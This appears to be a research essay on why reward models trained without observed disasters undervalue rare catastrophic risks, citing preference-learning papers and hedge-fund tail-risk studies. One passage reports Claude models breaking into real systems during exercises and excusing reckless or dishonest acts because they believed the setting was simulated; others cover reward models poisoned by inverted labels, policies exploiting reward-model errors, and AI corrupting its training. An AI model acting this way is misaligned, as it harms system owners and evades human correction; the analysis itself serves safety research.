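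How much survivorship bias matters depends on which events the selection removes. *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Li and Xu, 2002) argues, against the prevailing view, that the bias in the American equity premium is probably small. The American record still includes the crash of 1929 and the Depression, whereas the record from a sandbox without customer data includes no such episodes.

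Robot training data can lack collisions because people deliberately prevent them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how people stop a robot as it approaches an obstacle, so that it does not damage itself. Suppose the robot needs a metre to brake and an operator grabs it half a metre from a wall. The log ends without a collision, although the robot could not have prevented one by itself. Xue and colleagues call such a position "safe-yet-infeasible". A learning method that treats every logged position as equally safe will miss the danger, and more logs of such rescues won't help because they contain no collisions either. The operator's intervention is a warning, but it helps only if someone records it as one. Xue and colleagues instead supply the missing knowledge through a written description of what is unsafe.

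Developers often train robots to imitate expert demonstrations, so they filter out failures after they happen and keep the successes. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, blame this practice for the overly high scores that reward models now give robots' behaviour. They tested three such models against people's rankings of real robot runs. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models' rankings of pairs of runs matched people's 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks that involved using a tool, they matched only 52% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot that was supposed to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl. All three models still gave the run high scores, apparently because it looked like progress. These results do not isolate the effect of filtering, because the tool tasks may simply be harder to judge from video, and hitting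 a bowl is not a catastrophe. But they show that reward models can give high scores to a visible failure, which is easier to detect than a risk that has not materialised.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic suggests that because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may be biased towards concluding that they are in a simulation when they are unsure. It also found training episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website was fake. These made up about 0.025% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious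 case.

Anthropic offers this as a hypothesis, and some of its evidence counts against it. Such excuses became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, though one would expect the opposite if training had steadily encouraged them. The investigation found no single root cause. It examined the behaviour of policies and did not test whether a reward model had undervalued real-world harm. The incidents establish that a system's actions can have real consequences in a setting its developers believed was sealed, but not that the absence of real consequences from training caused the behaviour.

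### What a pretrained model already knows

The best argument against worrying about this problem is that a reward model is built on a language model trained on many accounts of deleted databases, failed backups and ruined companies. When asked whether to delete files without checking the backup, almost any current language model will give reasons not to. The reward model may therefore represent a catastrophe well even if it is missing from the comparisons, and could generalise to give it a low score.

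*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such knowledge can persist. The paper compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about love and relationships. The difference remained when Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both bases with identical comparisons and settings. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially. Another research group used a training method that preserves more of the base model, and its reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

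If a preference between "love" and "freedom" can survive that much training, an aversion to destroyed databases could plausibly survive a dataset in which no database is destroyed. Christian and colleagues did not test disasters, however. What a reward model inherits also depends on the base model, so designers who relied on this inheritance would be trusting values that they did not choose and may not have measured.

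Puri and Prakash tested a widely available reward model on 799 pairs of answers to requests for advice in eight areas, including medicine, law and computer security. Each pair had one sound answer and one that was plausible but harmful. The reward model never preferred the harmful answer, and it scored the sound one an average of 37 points higher. This looks encouraging, but it doesn't show what pretraining contributed, because the reward model's 26 million training pairs may well have included harmful advice. The language model it was built from assigned the harmful answer a higher probability per word in about a quarter of the pairs. That hints that later training produced much of the preference for sound answers, though a high probability doesn't imply approval.

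*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) reports testing its policies on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The policies had learned from a reward model and a separate cost model, neither of which had trained on these prompts. An AI judge found their answers less harmful than the starting policy's. This is evidence that training against harm can carry over to new prompts. But the test measured the policies' answers, not the scores from the reward and cost models, and a new prompt can involve a familiar kind of harm. A cleaner experiment would remove every example of one kind of harm from the comparisons and check whether the reward model still scored that harm low. Neither study did this.

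General knowledge also helps a reward model more with how bad a catastrophe would be than with how likely it is. A model can learn from internet text that losing a customer database is terrible. It is much less likely to learn there that a particular shortcut on one company's servers causes such a loss once in 10,000 runs. A pretrained model might rate the shortcut as vaguely risky, but whether the agent should take it depends on whether the chance of a loss is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

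Knowledge that a model has in words may not affect its scores. Tian and colleagues tried to improve one of their robot reward models, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge each video. Adding written descriptions of common failures, drawn from human evaluators' comments, made little or no difference. Adding video of real failures raised agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, agreement rose only when the examples also included scores showing how far the reward should fall at each moment. Newer models may do better, and recognising a spill on video demands more of a model's vision than reading an agent's log would. Still, the counterargument relies on the kind of knowledge in those written descriptions, which helped little if at all.

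### How easily the comparisons override it

Training on new comparisons can also displace what a reward model learned earlier. Puri and Prakash continued training the reward model that had made no mistakes, using only 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance in which they had deliberately labelled the harmful answer as the better one. The model then preferred harmful answers in 88% of test pairs after the medical training and 98% after the financial training, and most of those pairs came from areas outside the new training data. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about five points, so developers who relied on that test could easily have missed the change.

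The change was weaker on questions less like the training data. On broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the altered reward models preferred harmful answers in 17% and 37% of pairs. These experiments inverted the labels on purpose, which ordinary data collection does not do, so the rates are little evidence of what would happen to an ordinary reward model. But if labellers judge the maintenance agent by results, their comparisons will favour the shortcut almost every time, which would also train the reward model consistently in the wrong direction on a narrow set of cases.

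A control experiment by Puri and Prakash comes closer to the problem of missing catastrophes. They trained the reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labelled as better. None of this data involved harm. Before the training, the model preferred the harmful answer in none of the test pairs. Afterwards it did so in 9.5% of them, and in 22% of the medical pairs. The sound answer's average lead shrank from 37 points to 3. Part of that drop is a change of scale, because the training brought scores closer together in general, but a change of scale alone would not have reversed any preferences. Evidently, a reward model's aversion to harm can erode when its latest comparisons are about something else. The experiment did not test whether it also erodes when harmless pairs are mixed into a large, varied dataset from the start.

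Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, argues that reward models give overconfident and inconsistent scores to rare kinds of preference, even with a few examples to learn from, because the parts of the network that handle them get little training signal. Liu proposes an upper limit on the extra error for rare cases, which includes a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of rare examples. Four times as many examples would halve that term. With no examples, the limit is infinite, so it guarantees nothing about a catastrophe the reward model has never seen. The lack of a guarantee does not imply that the error is large. Liu's argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

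### When developers can afford to learn from failure

Developers could instead deploy the agent, wait for the disaster and add it to the data. This is reasonable in what Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, calls a low-stakes situation. In such a situation, no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. Developers then don't have to anticipate every unusual situation, because they can train on situations as they arise and correct mistakes before the mistakes add up to much.

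The maintenance agent may or may not meet this condition. On average, the first disaster comes after 10,000 shortcuts, which will have earned about 10,000, so the net loss is about 40,000. If developers then retrain the reward model on new data that show how large the loss was, the agent stops using the shortcut. If it goes on to do ten million more jobs, the net loss averages 0.004 per job, which most companies would accept.

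The longer the data loss goes unnoticed, the more damage the agent can do. If nobody tries to restore the lost data for months, and the agent takes the shortcut another 20,000 times in the meantime, it will destroy data about two more times. Christiano's condition therefore depends on how much damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, compared with everything at stake.

The low-stakes condition fails completely if the first disaster bankrupts the company, because there are no later jobs to spread the cost over. It also fails if an AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take control away from the people who would correct it. Even low stakes do not guarantee safety, because retraining fixes only the mistakes that someone recognises. Christiano points out that if people cannot understand what the system is doing, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small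 steps, none of them disastrous.

The same condition limits the trial of 150,000 runs. If developers ran the full trial on real servers, a shortcut with the true risk would destroy data about 15 times, for a total loss of 750,000. A sandbox would avoid those losses, but it would not measure the risk because it would lack real customer data and real backup failures.

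## Do human comparisons reveal a risk that has not struck, and how bad it would be?

Forward and option prices reflect traders' fear of a devaluation before one happens. A labeller's comparison reflects such fear only if the labeller judges ex ante, by what could have happened when the agent acted, rather than ex post, by what did happen.

The maintenance agent's shortcut gains 1 when it works and loses 50,000 once in 10,000 runs, while the careful procedure earns 0. Labellers who judge by results will usually rank the shortcut above the careful procedure. Labellers who know the odds and judge the gamble itself will rank the shortcut lower every time, even when it goes well. A reward model fitted to those judgements would learn to score the shortcut lower even if its data contained no disasters.

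### Judging results or judging decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of how people choose between two short segments of behaviour. The standard account is that people compare partial returns, meaning the sum of the rewards within each segment:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here R is the partial return and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so this is the Bradley–Terry model with sums of true rewards as the scores. The alternative is that people compare regret, which measures how far each segment falls short of the best available decisions:

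regret(A) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

The sum is over the steps in A. V\*(s) is the total reward an ideal agent could expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the total it could expect if it took action a there and acted ideally afterwards. An action that an ideal agent would choose has zero regret, however it turns out.

For the maintenance agent, V\* is 0 because the careful procedure is the best choice. Q\* for the shortcut is its average, −4, so its regret is 4 whether or not it destroys anything. If people judge by partial return, they prefer a shortcut that destroys nothing to a careful run with probability σ(1), or 73%. If they judge by regret, they prefer the careful run with probability σ(4), or 98%.

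Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the segment ends. The other escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's partial return, while the first car's crash falls outside the segment. The car about to crash therefore has the higher partial return, but it also has the higher regret. Their other example is buying a winning lottery ticket, which has a high partial return but also positive regret, because buying tickets loses money on average.

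A labeller has to look ahead from the end of the segment to see that the car will crash, but has to look back at what else could have happened to see that the ticket was a bad purchase. Knox and colleagues also define a simpler version of regret, which counts the rewards collected and the change in prospects from the first state to the last. This version would count against the speeding car but not the winning ticket. A lucky shortcut resembles the ticket because the disk is clean by the end of the run and no danger lies ahead, so a labeller who only looks ahead will find nothing wrong.

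The difference matters even with unlimited data. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky action has equal chances of winning an amount w and losing 10. The risky action is better only if w is more than 10. People who judge consistently by partial return will rank a win above the safe result, and the safe result above a loss, whether w is 9 or 11. Their comparisons are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot reveal which action is better.

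People who judge by regret change their answers when w passes 10. At 11 they prefer the risky action even when it loses, and at 9 they prefer the safe action even when the risky one wins. Knox and colleagues prove in general that comparing every possible pair of segments by regret identifies a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Their proof relies on regret being zero for ideal behaviour and positive for everything else, so the highest-ranked segments are the ideal ones. Together, these segments show which actions are best in every state.

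If every loss is removed from the example, labellers see only wins and safe results. With w at 9, people who judge by partial return choose the win, while people who judge by regret still choose the safe result. The regret-based labels therefore reflect the risk even though no loss appears in the data. But the theorem assumes that people can recognise the better decision, which here requires knowing how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Regret-based labels can pass on to a reward model only what the labellers already know about the risk.

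### How people actually judge

Knox and colleagues tested which account describes people better by having workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare short routes in a delivery game. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller gains and losses along the way. After excluding people who had not understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these choices modestly better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (guessing gives 0.69). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the choices people actually made.

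In that game the same action always had the same result, so both versions of regret give the same answer. The experiment therefore suggests that people look ahead from the point where a route ends, as they would with the speeding car. It doesn't show that they recognize a bad choice that turned out well by luck, as they would need to with the lottery ticket.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, extend the argument to chatbots. They cite psychological research suggesting that people judge a decision by imagining how it will turn out and what the alternatives would have led to, and they base a training method on regret. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, a small model won 55% of comparisons when trained this way, after a correction for length. It won 33% when trained with direct preference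 optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and 52% with a method based on people's aversion to losses. However, the preference data for this test were synthetic, and the data for the paper's mathematics tests recorded only which answers were correct. The results are evidence that the method trains good models, but they are weak evidence about whether human labellers judge decisions or results.

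### Asking labellers to judge the decision

If people can judge either way, designers might ask them to judge decisions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game.

Showing people each route's regret or partial return clearly shifted their choices towards the quantity they saw. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating either quantity requires the true reward, which designers do not have. Teaching people to work out the quantity also succeeded, with ten people in each group. The researchers then trained people on the delivery game and tested them on a different game, about a spaceship. Training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is laborious to calculate and people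 in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people's choices were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

The easiest approach is to reword the question. When the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, instead of which path people preferred, choices moved towards partial return. When they asked which path reflected better decision-making, choices moved only slightly towards regret, and the change was not statistically significant.

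A further experiment introduced luck by adding tunnels that sent the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map, so a poor decision could end well. This experiment comes closest to testing whether a question can make people judge the gamble, and the question about decision-making again had no significant effect. Another question significantly shifted choices towards regret, although the researchers had designed it to draw attention to where the van ended up. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and the shift towards regret may be a fluke.

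Even a perfectly worded question would not give labellers all the information they need. The researchers had taught everyone how the tunnels worked, and every exit was equally likely. A labeller reading an agent's log is not taught about backups in this way, and would have to learn elsewhere that the shortcut fails once in 10,000 runs.

Labellers' judgements may also be less settled than either account assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), labellers failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and reward models learned from the resulting unstable labels without any visible change in standard measures of quality. The paper recommends, among other things, that labellers commit to explicit criteria before they choose. For an agent with access to customer data, one criterion could be whether it confirmed that a backup existed, which a labeller can check without estimating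 any probability.

### What experience teaches about rare events

Without such a criterion, labellers will base much of their sense of the odds on the runs they have reviewed. People who learn about rare events this way tend to underweight them. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes "decisions from description", in which people can read a summary of the possible outcomes, from "decisions from experience", in which they have only their own past encounters to go on. One of its examples of the latter is deciding whether to back up a hard drive.

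In the usual experiment, as *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* explains, people see two buttons on a screen, each with a hidden set of payoffs, and learn by clicking. In a 2003 study by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, one option was a sure loss of 3 and the other a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, yet people chose it 60% of the time. Experience can also override a description. In another experiment, people read that they could accept a sure loss of 1 or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They tended to prefer the sure loss at first, but switched to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds.

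Researchers disagree about why people underweight rare events when they decide from experience. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* reviews two common explanations: people draw too few samples to meet the rare event often, and they give more weight to recent events, which are usually ordinary. Some psychologists have argued that small samples account for the effect, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, contend that sampling error does not fully explain it.

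Small samples alone are a problem for reward models. Someone who reviews a few hundred examples of a shortcut will probably see no disaster and can reasonably conclude that the shortcut is fine. If people also underweight the disasters they do see, the labels will be too lenient even when the data contain one or two.

Telling labellers the odds can cause the opposite error, because people tend to overweight rare events that they read about. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, the shortcut is worth taking, but a labeller who treated the risk as ten times larger would reject it. The size of this distortion is hard to predict because the two experiments above used probabilities of 10% and 5%, far higher than 1 in 10,000, and their participants were choosing for themselves rather than grading an agent.

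### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend the reverse of ex ante labelling, which is to collect ratings in hindsight. They point out that a person who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly rating a prediction about what will happen next. The chatbot can influence that prediction, so training on such ratings rewards it for making people too optimistic. To avoid exposing people to real harm, they have a language model simulate what the user would do and what would follow, and the rater sees this simulated result before giving a score.

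Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on each kind of feedback, using a larger language model in place of human raters, and then tested the assistants on 200 people. For example, a shopper might need an 8K television and have to ask the assistant which models offered that resolution. True utility was −1 for a purchase that failed to meet the shopper's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

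| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants equally well until they learned whether the item they had bought met their needs. Hindsight corrected their ratings because the problem was common and immediately visible in the outcome. A risk of 1 in 10,000 rarely shows up in the outcome. If raters see one result per run, they will approve of the shortcut about 9,999 times in 10,000 and condemn it once, just as they would if they judged by partial return.

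Simulation only partly solves this. Liang and colleagues define the value of an action in hindsight as an average over all the outcomes the simulator can produce, which is close to an ex ante judgement. But they estimate that average from sampled outcomes, and a few hundred samples will probably contain no disaster either, even if the simulator has the odds exactly right. A simulator built without the knowledge that some servers have broken backups will never produce one.

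Their findings are still a reason not to rely on labellers' foresight when the agent controls what labellers know. If the agent's log falsely reports that a backup exists, a careful labeller will reasonably approve the deletion. To judge a gamble soundly ex ante, a labeller needs accurate information about the situation at the time, from a source other than the agent, and must not know how the gamble turned out.

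Two methods use later events to train foresight. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model predicts events without access to later information and earns rewards according to how they turned out. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), an agent predicts how a task will unfold and learns from the predictions of a second copy that has access to the completed run. Both methods could help with failures that happen fairly often. But if no run in the data ends in disaster, a forecast of zero risk scores best under any of the usual scoring rules, and the copy with hindsight has no disaster to learn from.

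### Why a comparison barely registers severity

Suppose a disaster does appear in the data, and labellers rank it below every other run. Each comparison records only that the disaster lost, just as another comparison might record that a response with a spelling mistake lost.

The Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison is −ln σ(g), where g is the winner's score minus the loser's. The push to widen the gap is the slope of this loss, 1 − σ(g), which soon fades:

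| Gap between the scores | Push to widen it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |

If every training step widened the gap by exactly this amount, the gap would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. It would be about 14 after a million steps, and reaching 50,000 would take around e^50,000 steps.

Labelling errors stop the reward gap from growing even sooner. If labellers pick the worse run once in 1,000 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln 999, or about 6.9, whether that run destroyed a database or misspelled a word. The gap measures how consistently people choose the better run, and they can be as consistent about trivial faults as about terrible ones.

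Gaps in real reward models can be wider, because many comparisons adjust the same parameters. In tests by Puri and Prakash, sound advice outscored harmful advice by an average of 37 points. Even a gap that size is far too small. If a lucky shortcut scores 1 and a destroyed database scores −37, the shortcut's average is +0.996 instead of −4. To make the shortcut the worse choice, the penalty for disaster would have to be about 10,000 times the reward for a lucky run.

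Ex ante judgement, made before the outcome is known, partly avoids this problem. A labeller who multiplies the loss by its probability compares an expected value of −4 with 0, and a Bradley–Terry model can easily represent a gap of 4. But the labeller must then know both how likely the disaster is and how bad it would be.

### What rankings cannot reveal

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that ordinal feedback, which records only which response is better, cannot guarantee the right choice between models. For example, model A might give safe medical advice where model B makes a dangerous error, while B has better spelling and style on two other prompts. B would then win two of the three comparisons. If avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is far better overall, but the rankings do not show this.

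The proof uses only two prompts. Model 1 is better on one prompt and model 2 on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their ordinal data are identical. Any algorithm that uses only these data must choose the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them. More data won't help, because the developers agree on every comparison the algorithm could request.

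Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people express a preference does not show how strong it is, though a defender of the Bradley–Terry model might say it does. People would choose correct spelling over an obvious mistake, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, nearly 100% of the time, even though dangerous advice can do far more harm. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

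Graded labels add some of the missing information. In the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, labellers compare two responses on a scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Developers have mostly used such grades to adjust the loss by hand-picked amounts, for example by requiring a reward gap three points wider for the top grade. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead use training to learn the reward gaps at which labellers move from one grade to the next.

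On a standard test, this reduced a reward model's errors from 433 to 282. In those errors, the wrong response's average lead over the right one fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training had produced leads as large as 20. The leads may have shrunk partly because the method penalises large thresholds, which could reduce the scale of all the scores, but the number of errors does not depend on scale.

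The top grade has no upper limit, however, so graded labels have the same problem at larger gaps. Let ζ be the gap at which labellers begin to say "significantly better". Under Afsharrad and colleagues' probabilistic model, the push to widen a gap g for a pair with that grade is 1 − σ(g − ζ). If ζ is 4, the push falls to 0.0067 at a gap of 9 instead of 5. Adding grades would increase the gap at which this happens, but a labeller who has used the top grade for a wrong date still couldn't give a higher one for a destroyed database.

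### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is cardinal feedback, which also says how much better one response is. They ask labellers how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse response with the better one. If the answer is w, training adjusts the scores to minimise

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where y′ is the better response. The push to widen the gap is now proportional to the amount still missing, so it doesn't fade until the gap reaches w, even if w is 50,000. They prove that with a price for every pair of responses to every prompt, maximising the average score selects the best available model. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to labellers however much they have already spent.

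Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses. They said this took 6% to 10% longer than plain comparisons. Many of the prices look sensible. A useful answer about data structures was worth 6.34 more than a meaningless error code, while a slightly more formal account of the nuclear family was worth 0.13 more than the alternative. On pairs that neither model had trained on, a model trained on prices predicted the labellers' prices with a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained on plain comparisons. Some advantage is unsurprising, because only the first model had learned from prices, but the result suggests that prices contain information that plain comparisons lack.

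Using the prices in training also improved the results. In a small test, labellers chose between two whole models that differed on three prompts. The price-based version of DPO favoured the model they preferred in 90% of cases, and ordinary DPO in 83%. With simulated preferences, training on the size of each preference gave a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000.

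With the real prices, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time for the price-based method and 51.1% for ordinary DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its price, the price-based method led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on style, 55.6% to 66.7%, but better on more important things, which is a tradeoff a reward model needs to make when a disaster is at stake.

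### Can people price a catastrophe they have never met?

The evidence on willingness to pay comes from labellers pricing chatbot answers, and it may not carry over to disasters. After adjustment for differences between labellers, Whitfill and Slocum's prices cluster around the middle and become rare very quickly towards the extremes. The answers may have contained nothing extreme, or labellers may compress large differences into a familiar range, but we can't tell from the data which. Labellers also didn't have to pay the prices they stated, and people may be careless with hypothetical money, especially when pricing harms they have never had to pay for.

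The procedure's fixed budget would make the recorded price of a catastrophe too low even if a labeller judged it correctly, because no price can exceed the budget. If the budget is 100 dollars, a labeller can offer all of it to prevent the loss of the database, but the recorded loss is still only 100 dollars.

The other problem is the adjustment between labellers, which divides each person's prices by their standard deviation. Suppose someone prices 999 ordinary improvements at about 1 each and one avoided catastrophe at 50,000. The standard deviation is about 1,580, so the catastrophe becomes roughly 32 on the common scale and this labeller's ordinary prices shrink to almost nothing. A labeller who never met a catastrophe keeps ordinary prices near their usual size. When training combines the two sets of labels, the catastrophe therefore appears about 32 times as important as an ordinary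 improvement, instead of 50,000 times. Leaving out the adjustment would preserve the 50,000, but the squared loss would let one careless extreme answer outweigh thousands of careful ones.

Labellers might find it easier to choose between gambles, which Whitfill and Slocum suggest for future research. A designer could ask how small the risk of losing the database would have to be before a ten-dollar check was worth skipping. Someone who answers 1 in 100,000 implicitly values the database at a million dollars. This works because choices between gambles, unlike rankings of results, show how large one loss is relative to another. Knox and colleagues' theorem about regret uses the same principle.

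However, people overweight small probabilities when they read about them. A labeller who values the database at a million dollars, but treats every tiny risk as ten times larger than it is, would answer 1 in a million. The designer would then infer a value of ten million. This error favours caution, which may be tolerable for a database but does more harm if every action has some remote danger that a labeller can imagine.

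Developers can also score harm separately, as in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, which trained policies with a reward model and a separate cost model. Labellers can then say which response is more harmful without weighing harm against helpfulness or giving credit for good writing. But if developers fit the cost model to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, the gaps between its scores will stop growing in the same way. The model may rank a destroyed database as worse than a delay without representing how much worse. It will also give a low harm score to a risky shortcut that happened to work, unless labellers count taking the risk as harm.

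A separate harm score lets designers decide for themselves how much harm should count against helpfulness. A company can estimate from its own accounts what losing the customer database would cost, and attach that figure to every run that destroys it. To correctly score the runs that put the database at risk but didn't destroy it, designers would still need to know how likely the loss was.

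## What happens when a policy is optimised against such a reward model?

A reward model's errors do more harm once a policy is trained against it, because training moves the policy towards behaviour the reward model overvalues. Suppose the maintenance agent initially uses the shortcut in 1% of its runs. The shortcut destroys data once in 10,000 attempts, so the agent loses data about once in a million runs. Every use of the shortcut in the reward model's training data was harmless, so the model scores the shortcut at 1 and the careful procedure at 0.

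The usual training objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. It is maximised exactly by multiplying each response's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, the shortcut's one-point lead in score multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The agent then uses the shortcut in 99.6% of its runs and loses data in about 100 runs per million. Its average score rises from 0.01 to almost 1, while its true average reward falls from −0.04 to about −4.

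### Selection for hidden losses

Training on calm data favours risk even among policies that are equally good. As with investment returns, a record without losses overstates a policy's true value by about its expected loss, so among policies with the same true value, the one with the largest expected loss gets the highest score. For example, three policies all have a true value of 0 if a careful one always earns 0, a second gains 1 but loses about 10,000 once in 10,000 runs, and a third gains 5 but loses about 50,000 just as often. On calm data, they score 0, 1 and 5.

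In practice, policies differ in true value as well. Suppose true value and hidden loss vary independently across the candidates and are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Hidden loss then accounts for 90% of the variance in scores and, on average, 90% of the winner's lead. True value still improves a little in this case, but it gets worse if the riskier candidates are also worse on balance, as the shortcut is.

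### Funds that sell insurance against crashes

In finance, the pattern of small, steady gains and a rare, ruinous loss is called a Taleb distribution, after the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, constructed an example from actual market prices between 1992 and 1999. An imaginary hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, only sold put options on the S&P 500 index of American shares. Such an option pays its holder if the index falls below an agreed level, in this case about 7% below its level when the option was sold, so selling one is like selling insurance against a crash.

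| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The Sharpe ratio divides the return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation. It is a common way to adjust for risk, but it made this fund look twice as good as the index.

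The fund's first trade illustrates the danger. In December 1991, with $10 million of capital and the index at 387, the fund collected about $1.06 million by selling 2,300 contracts that would pay out if the index was below 360 in March. The index had fallen 20% in a single day in October 1987. A 19% fall by March would have wiped out the income from the trade and all of the fund's capital, and a 30% fall would have cost nearly twice the capital.

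The 1990s did include a smaller crisis, which followed Russia's default in August 1998. The fund lost 18% that month and 16% the next, but finished the year up 87%. Even with those losses, its record didn't show how much it would lose in a crash. An investor couldn't easily have measured that risk by waiting for more data either, because according to Lo, estimating a yearly probability of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data.

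Disclosure might not have helped either. Lo describes a second version of the fund that reproduces the payoff of selling a put option by trading shares with borrowed money. Its weekly trades look like those of a manager who buys when prices fall and sells when they rise. An investor who saw such trades in 500 securities could easily miss their combined risk. A labeller who reads an agent's log step by step could also miss a danger if no single step looks reckless.

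Foster and Young (2007) prove in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can use options to mimic any record of success for a while. Suppose a fund with 100 dollars sells bets that pay out 110 dollars if a one-in-eleven event occurs. At a fair price, it collects 10 dollars. The fund ends up with 110 dollars ten times in eleven and with nothing otherwise, so its average is still 100 dollars. A manager who repeats this every year has a 38.6% chance of beating a safe investment by 10% in each of ten years.

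Foster and Young point out that it hardly matters to investors whether these managers are frauds or have deceived themselves. Reinforcement learning can also produce a policy with hidden risks that nobody intended, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more likely whatever the reason for the high score. Foster and Young also find that changing how managers are paid does not solve the problem. Any penalty harsh enough to keep out unskilled managers who care only about average earnings would keep out skilled ones too, so investors need evidence besides the record of returns.

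Makarov and Plantin (2015) are more hopeful in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*. In their model, taking hidden tail risk is the best way for a manager to fake skill, and impatient managers are more likely to do so. They propose long-term contracts that adjust the date of payment to the manager's cumulative performance. An agent whose score is final at the end of each run resembles an impatient manager, since later losses don't reduce its score.

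Picking the best of many records makes the problem worse. Lo calculates that if 30 funds have no skill, the best will have an apparent Sharpe ratio of about 2 by luck alone. By the same arithmetic, if 30 policies have equal true value and normally distributed hidden losses, the highest-scoring policy's hidden loss will be about two standard deviations above average. A longer record would show that the fund was lucky, but it would reveal the policy's hidden loss only if it included a disaster.

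Real funds also earn more for exposure to disasters. *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) finds that funds that lose value when crash risk rises earn over 6 percentage points a year more than funds that hedge against it, after controlling for other common influences. It interprets a significant part of hedge fund returns as payment for selling disaster insurance. Like the equity premium, this extra return can be fair pay for bearing risk, so it is not evidence that investors are wrong about these funds.

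An AI agent that takes a rare risk may gain less for it than a seller of crash insurance does. Buyers of the insurance pay a price that reflects the danger, so the seller gets at least some compensation. An agent that skips a backup check gains only the time the check would have taken, however valuable the data it could lose, because no market adjusts the gain to the risk.

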